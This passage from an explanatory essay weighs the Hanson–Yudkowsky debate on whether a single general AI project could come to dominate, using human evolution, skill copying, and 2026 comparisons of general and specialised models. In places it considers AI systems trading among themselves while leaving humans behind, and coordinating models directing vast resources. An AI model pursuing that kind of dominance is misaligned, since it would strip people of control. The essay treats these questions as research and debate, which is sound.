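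Andrea Manica, one of the researchers, told the *New York Times* that the change came from "a ramping up of social networks, of movement of ideas" (Zimmer, 2025). Some groups may have had the necessary skills much earlier. *Humans in Africa's wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago* places people in the rainforest of what is now Côte d'Ivoire some 80,000 years before the wider expansion. In the University of Michigan's *Homo sapiens*, Stewart says that most major cognitive advances had probably already occurred in the ancestor we share with Neanderthals.

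This evidence suggests that a capable brain wasn't enough for humans to spread so widely. It compares humans only with other humans and their close relatives, so it does little to explain why chimpanzees never started. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes the view that a mind like a chimpanzee's needed only small changes to social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention before it could rely more on social learning. *The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further and treats advanced human cognition as a result of selection for passing on culture. If so, better brains and richer culture promoted each other, and Hanson can't credit culture alone.

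Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether apes could join human society. Yudkowsky mentioned Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills by watching researchers teach his mother but never became a scientist. Hanson answered that few animal species will take orders, and that chimpanzees could do many jobs if they were willing. That may explain why chimpanzees don't work in warehouses, but it explains the lack of chimpanzee scientists less well, because Kanzi learned willingly and still reached a limit. Hanson also answered that people of low intelligence can't do top-level science either, and that nobody has reason to think their brains lack a special component.

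The small changes that made culture possible could count as an improvement in design, which is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson allowed for this at Jane Street and asked how many more such improvements there could be. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap between chimpanzees and humans in understanding and technology is a step from zero to one, which can't be repeated. Although a species can acquire language only once, in the simple model above, raising copying accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the stock of skills by ten again, and with perfect copying the stock never stops growing. Software can be copied perfectly, so the human case doesn't rule out a second jump.

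The rest of Hanson's reply doesn't depend on what caused the first revolution. In a comment on the dialogue, he pointed out that species can't easily exchange useful genes, so improvements to the human brain could spread only as humans themselves spread. Chimpanzees could neither copy the advantage nor contribute enough to share in it. Later revolutions had no such barrier. He estimated that farming spread roughly half through farmers taking over territory and half through locals copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from its early start in the Industrial Revolution, but it needed the wider economy and others could copy it. Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to other AIs in the same way, and why that AI would fight when it could trade.

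Earlier in the same exchange, Yudkowsky had remarked that even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, a person couldn't install a better cortex. This doesn't refute Hanson's point about rival AI projects, but it points to a different danger, that AIs might copy from and trade with one another while people, like the chimpanzees, could do neither. At the end of the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky noted that those with biological brains could be left behind even if no single project won.

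Hanson's last point is that humans prevailed as a society. He said that if a group of people with somewhat better brains lived alone in a forest, everyone else would still outcompete them, because the wider society has built up so much more. That society relies on a division of labour. *How Economics Shaped Human Nature* (2011) observes that people make their living in thousands of different ways, while all chimpanzees make theirs in the same way.

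Yudkowsky also values specialisation. He suspected that one person thinking about a subject for a lifetime adds more than a hundred farmers thinking about it occasionally. But he traced professional specialisation to farming, and people had reached rainforests and the Arctic tens of thousands of years earlier, so professions can't explain the original spread. A looser kind of cooperation might explain it. Stewart suggests that food sharing between unrelated people and long-distance exchange helped *Homo sapiens* adapt to new places and replace other human species.

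### What the reply rescues

Humans dominate many niches, which refutes the ecological rule that no species can. Hanson explains how they did it, but they are still an exception to the rule. Specialists did not keep them out of those niches. The weaker claim that specialists do best within their own niche still holds, but only because many of those specialists are now human. A Sri Lankan monkey hunter and an Arctic mammoth hunter, for example, were both specialists, and their brains had the same general design.

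The reply is stronger as a defence of the claim that no single AI project will win. One species came to dominate, but no tribe or person within it did, because people could copy and trade with their neighbours. The lesson for AI depends on whether rival projects are more like tribes or species. Hanson expects a large industry with shared standards, in which ideas leak constantly. Yudkowsky expects the first AI that really works to be a one-of-a-kind prototype from a single research project.

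The human case also allows for a mixture of the two views, since a general design can dominate everywhere while the individuals that share it specialise. But the human case differs from AI in that one company could own every copy of an AI, while nobody owns the human species.

### When skills can be copied

Human specialisation may also be a poor guide to AI because it rests partly on human limits. Learning a profession takes years, and nobody can copy the resulting skill into another person. The online essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that people use trade, contracts and prices to work around such limits. If one AI mastered contract law, its owner could copy its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and every copy would have the skill at once. The essay questions why such AIs would stay separate enough to need trade.

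Copying a whole model is easy, but moving one skill between copies that have since learned different things is not. Suppose one copy learns law and another learns medicine. Overwriting the second with the first erases what the second learned about medicine. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that copies may become incompatible if they keep updating their weights. They could exchange written notes instead, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and training on new material can make it forget old skills. According to the essay, progress in continual learning should solve the problem of forgetting.

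Running costs are another reason to specialise. The essay responds to Seb Krier, who had written that models have limited room for context and cost money to run. A narrow model that drafts contracts as well as a general one will get the work if it is sufficiently cheaper. Private information also keeps copies of a model separate, since two firms that use the same model won't want it to pool their secrets.

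The essay argues in reply that most jobs require little job-specific knowledge. People become competent in most jobs within six months to three years, and part of what they learn in that time is general skill that an AI would already have. A single model could also hold the knowledge for several jobs and switch between them. This is a good answer for skills that fit within the model's capacity, but it doesn't address running costs or secrets.

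Copying can even encourage specialisation. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, considered a world of brain emulations in which an owner can train one worker and then copy the graduate. Putting a million people through a 1,000-hour course takes a billion hours, whereas training one emulation and making a million copies takes only 1,000 hours of study. Training therefore becomes worthwhile even for a very narrow job. Shulman imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all specialised in a single programming language until copies of Bob, who knows a newer language, replace them.

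That world has many specialists but few original models, so it needn't have many independent owners. A company can copy its own model freely, while its rivals have to steal it, license it or make the same discoveries themselves. This is the nearest thing in AI to a barrier between species, and Hanson's reply works only if ideas spread quickly between companies. The essay otherwise rejects the economists' picture, but it says that AI companies soon absorb one another's innovations.

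## General and specialised AI systems compared

One large language model can write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions, which seems to count against Hanson's view that ability comes from many specific tools. How far it does depends on what "general" means, because people use the word for three different things:

- **Broad training:** a model learns from many kinds of data.
- **Broad use:** one model serves many tasks.
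- **Economic dominance:** one system does so much of the world's work that nobody can compete with it.

A model trained on broad data can have a narrow use. For example, a company might train a model on much of the public internet and then use it only for contracts. A model can also be good at many tasks without dominating other systems. FOOM is a claim about dominance, so a model's ability at many tasks is only indirect evidence for it.

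### How a general model can become a specialist

Developers can specialise a general model after its main training in several ways. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on examples of one job. In distillation, they train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, to imitate a larger one's answers. They can also leave the model unchanged and give it other programs as tools, so that a model that plays chess badly can use a chess engine.

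Training a model on other tasks often makes it better at a single task, because many tasks have too little data of their own. Under the simple trade-off from ecology, it should make the model worse. Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, for example, are far too little text to learn English from, but a model already trained on a lot of other English only has to learn what is special about the sonnets. Translation systems for languages with little written text also improve when they train on other languages.

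Training on related tasks can help when a model has few examples of its own task. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error on a task is 100 divided by its number of training examples, plus 0.2 if some examples come from other tasks and don't quite fit. A specialised model with 100 examples of its own task has an error of 1. Adding 900 examples from related tasks reduces the error to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. But a specialised model with 10,000 of its own examples has an error of 0.01, and mixing in other tasks would raise it above 0.2. Fine-tuning can give some of the benefits of both approaches, because the model learns what the tasks share and then corrects for the poor fit.

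### From Atari games to GPT-3

Before large language models, using a separate system for each task usually worked better than using one system for all of them. For example, it was easier to build one program for each Atari game than one program that played all of them well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, seemed to be a counterexample. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it did fairly well on a wide range of language tasks.

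A general model can do fairly well on many tasks without beating the best specialised system on each. The stronger argument for GPT-3 was about cost. If a general model costs $10 million to build and a narrow system of equal quality for one task costs $100,000, the general model is cheaper for anyone who needs more than 100 different tasks done. GPT-3 was also easier to use, because people could describe a task in ordinary words, with a few examples, even if nobody had built a system for it.

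### How the debate's predictions fared

The success of language models also bears on several predictions that Hanson and Yudkowsky made between 2008 and 2011.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, the hand-built store of knowledge, a promising approach? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yudkowsky was right |
| What would progress mostly need? | Computing power and content | Better algorithms | Closer to Hanson |
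| Would AI designs converge, so that improvements spread? | Yes | Mostly not | Closer to Hanson |
| Could a good design do without most human knowledge? | No | Yes | Unclear |

Yudkowsky guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Since 2012, most progress has instead come with huge increases in computing power, though someone with today's methods might still have got a long way on 2008 hardware. On the third question, most leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help every company. But two models can't easily exchange what they have learned unless they began from the same trained model, and companies still retrain their systems often. The answer to the fourth question is unclear because AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without any human games, whereas language models learn from a large share of everything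 people have written.

Hanson comes out slightly ahead on this list, but it omits the most important question here, which is whether one fairly simple system could learn many different tasks. Yudkowsky later said that, on Hanson's view, nothing like GPT-3 should exist. Hanson never made a prediction that definite, and Yudkowsky didn't clearly predict GPT-3 either. Still, GPT-3's success is a problem for Hanson's premise that general insights add little. Yudkowsky said in the debate that it would be hard to build a machine that matched people at biology research but couldn't also learn many other jobs. That looks like a good prediction now that general models are designing proteins.

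### Head-to-head tests

In materials science, a small specialised model has scored about as well as the best general ones. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 multiple-choice problems from real research, mostly about what an experiment found. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra scored 53.7%, the highest of the general models. Chen and colleagues then further trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, on about 11 billion tokens (pieces of words), mostly from materials papers. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, which is too close to GPT-6-Astra's to show that it is better.

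The adapted model uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, so it should be much cheaper to run than a frontier model. The extra training also did little harm to its general abilities. Its average on six general tests rose from 79.0 to 79.8, although its score on one of them fell by 2.3 points. A fifth of the extra training text was general material, which may have kept it from forgetting other skills. One reason for caution is that Chen and colleagues both wrote the specialist test and trained the model, and they aimed the training at weaknesses the test had revealed. They did keep the test problems out of the training data.

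*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much performance a model loses by being general. The task is to find relations in a text, such as who works for whom. Small models tuned on general texts scored 0.772 out of 1 on such texts, and those tuned on literary texts scored 0.789 on literature. Models tuned on both scored 0.753 on general texts and 0.763 on literature, which is about 0.02 and nearly 0.03 lower. That loss may be acceptable to avoid sorting the texts and maintaining two models.

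The same small models rivalled frontier models at far lower cost, but the frontier models had seen no examples of the task. A specialist should do well on this kind of task because it is narrow and has plenty of training examples.

Specialised models do worse than general ones on questions that need several kinds of knowledge at once. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), models had to combine scientific knowledge with images and details from particular experiments. Four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%, and the best of them reached 29.0%, while 24 general models averaged 37.3%. These averages mix very different models, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from specialisation.

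*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing a general model with 8 billion parameters against UltraMedical, a version of the same model fine-tuned for medicine. UltraMedical did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The fine-tuning seems to have made the model rely too heavily on the parts of its network that respond to jargon, without improving its medical knowledge. The result is similar to that of the specialist antlion that caught less prey than a generalist in its own soil.

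Elsewhere in medicine, whether general or specialised systems do better depends on the test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study in which general models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, along with a reply that the benchmarks were too limited to support that conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts judged answers to questions from real medical work, and the specialised tool OpenEvidence ranked first.

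A general model can also perform worse because of how people use it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared the same models in a setting built for one kind of task and in a general setting that covered several. Most did 10% to 30% worse in the general setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on reasoning tasks fell by more than 60%. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the result suggests that a company might gain from giving copies of one model separate, narrow jobs, even if it never trains a specialist.

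### Protein design

Specialised models have dominated protein design in recent years, but general models are catching up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes models that design proteins using only reasoning and code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, but specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

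The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 GPT-6.2 protein designs tested in the laboratory, or 10.9%, attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported 19%. These figures come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test, RFdiffusion scored 27.8% and GPT-6.2 slightly less, while a newer, unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7%. Nobody has yet confirmed that lead in a laboratory, but it suggests that RFdiffusion's advantage was temporary.

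Anthropic gave its general models specialised tools for protein design. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude chose where on each target a protein should attach, ran several public design programs, improved the results and picked the final candidates. It succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Between 22.6% and 35.1% of its designs worked, depending on the model and on whether it handled the targets together or one at a time. The usual rate is 10% to 15%.

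In the runs that covered all the targets together, the specialised programs could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, or $25,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Claude did work that usually takes human experts weeks, while the specialised programs still did their own part. Among the general models, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded against a difficult target, TNFα, on which the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed.

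### Must specialists win?

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that specialised AI systems will keep their advantage over general ones. They think an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

The argument that no single general AI will dominate starts from the ecological trade-off. It relies on a 2012 review by Forister and colleagues for the claim that a generalist never has the ideal combination of traits for any one environment. But that review, like the experiments on yeast and antlions, casts doubt on any simple trade-off. Biology gives a reason to look for a penalty for generality in AI, but doesn't establish that there is one.

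Competition between firms removes products that cost too much or work too badly, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect the same to happen to AI systems. This is true, but competition doesn't favour narrow systems in particular. A buyer who can't predict next month's tasks may prefer a general model that is slightly worse at each of them, just as an animal in a changing environment may do best as a generalist.

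The argument that no single general AI will dominate also relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. Suppose, for example, that a program is given two binary digits and has to guess a third. Among the eight possible three-digit sequences, each starting pair is followed by 0 once and by 1 once, so every rule for guessing is right in half the cases.

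The theorem is a good objection to defining general intelligence as being good at literally everything. It is much less relevant to useful tasks, because real-world problems aren't a random sample of all possible problems. Languages share grammatical structure, for example, and the same physics applies to proteins and laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a fixed supply of energy, divided among more and more tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. That would follow if work on one task never helped with another, but they accept that it can when tasks have a common structure.

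Those who argue that no single general AI will dominate have better evidence in negative transfer, where training on one task harms performance on another. Some large models deal with this by sending each query to only part of the network, and they regard such models as specialised on the inside. That may be right, but it makes their prediction hard to test. If a general model matched the best protein-folding system, they could say it had recovered specialisation internally, even though its owner would still have one product that did both jobs.

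The main example in the argument that no single general AI will dominate is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structures because its developers built it for that task. Another example is that chess programs easily beat Magnus Carlsen, but this compares specialised programs with a person, so it isn't evidence of how they would do against a general AI. AlphaFold is the better example, though it dates from 2021, and the MotifBench scores suggest that a general model can overtake a specialist in at least one related task.

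Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. But they argue that a system may need less and less built-in knowledge of proteins and still benefit from working only on proteins. This is plausible, and the materials model fits it well, although that model began as a general one and received its specialised training afterwards.

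Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims could be true without settling the disagreement about AI, because an economy needs only the tasks that people find useful.

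Goldfeder and colleagues propose a surprisingly general goal. They want AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. Hanson doubted that learning is a single skill that can be improved. If it is, a company with the fastest-learning AI could produce specialists for every industry, and specialisation would do little to keep that company from dominating.

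### General models as coordinators

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that general models will survive by specialising in understanding problems and dividing up the work, while smaller models do most of that work. General models would then fill one specialised role among others. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model can call on 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

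His case depends on how training costs grow with model size. A model with ten times as many parameters also needs about ten times as much training data, so it costs roughly 100 times as much to train. The budget for training one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore pay for training 100 models with 50 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have ten times as many parameters as the large one, and each would be much cheaper to run.

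This probably overstates the gain, because every small model needs some of the same basic knowledge. Suppose each of the 100 models uses 40 billion parameters for language and reasoning and the other 10 billion for its speciality. Together they hold 40 billion parameters' worth of shared knowledge and 1,000 billion of specialised knowledge. That is about twice what the single large model holds, instead of ten times.

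Drexler made an earlier version of the proposal in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He argued that general intelligence could consist of many coordinated services, including services that develop new AI, without any single system that does everything. A general system has an advantage if people can't foresee which tasks they will need, or if building and choosing narrow systems takes a long time. It also avoids the work of coordinating several systems. Drexler's answer is that AI will itself become good at building and coordinating specialised systems.

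So far the evidence is mixed. Drexler admits that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. He also says that companies kept enlarging general models because money was easier to find than experts who could train and check specialised ones. AI assistance may now be ending that shortage of experts. In Anthropic's protein experiment, a general model coordinated specialised systems well.

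Drexler thinks this arrangement would let many more organisations contribute, since a hospital could train a cardiology model without building a general one. But he warns that a coordinating model could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own. The power this gives its owner depends on whether rival coordinators can use the same specialist models.
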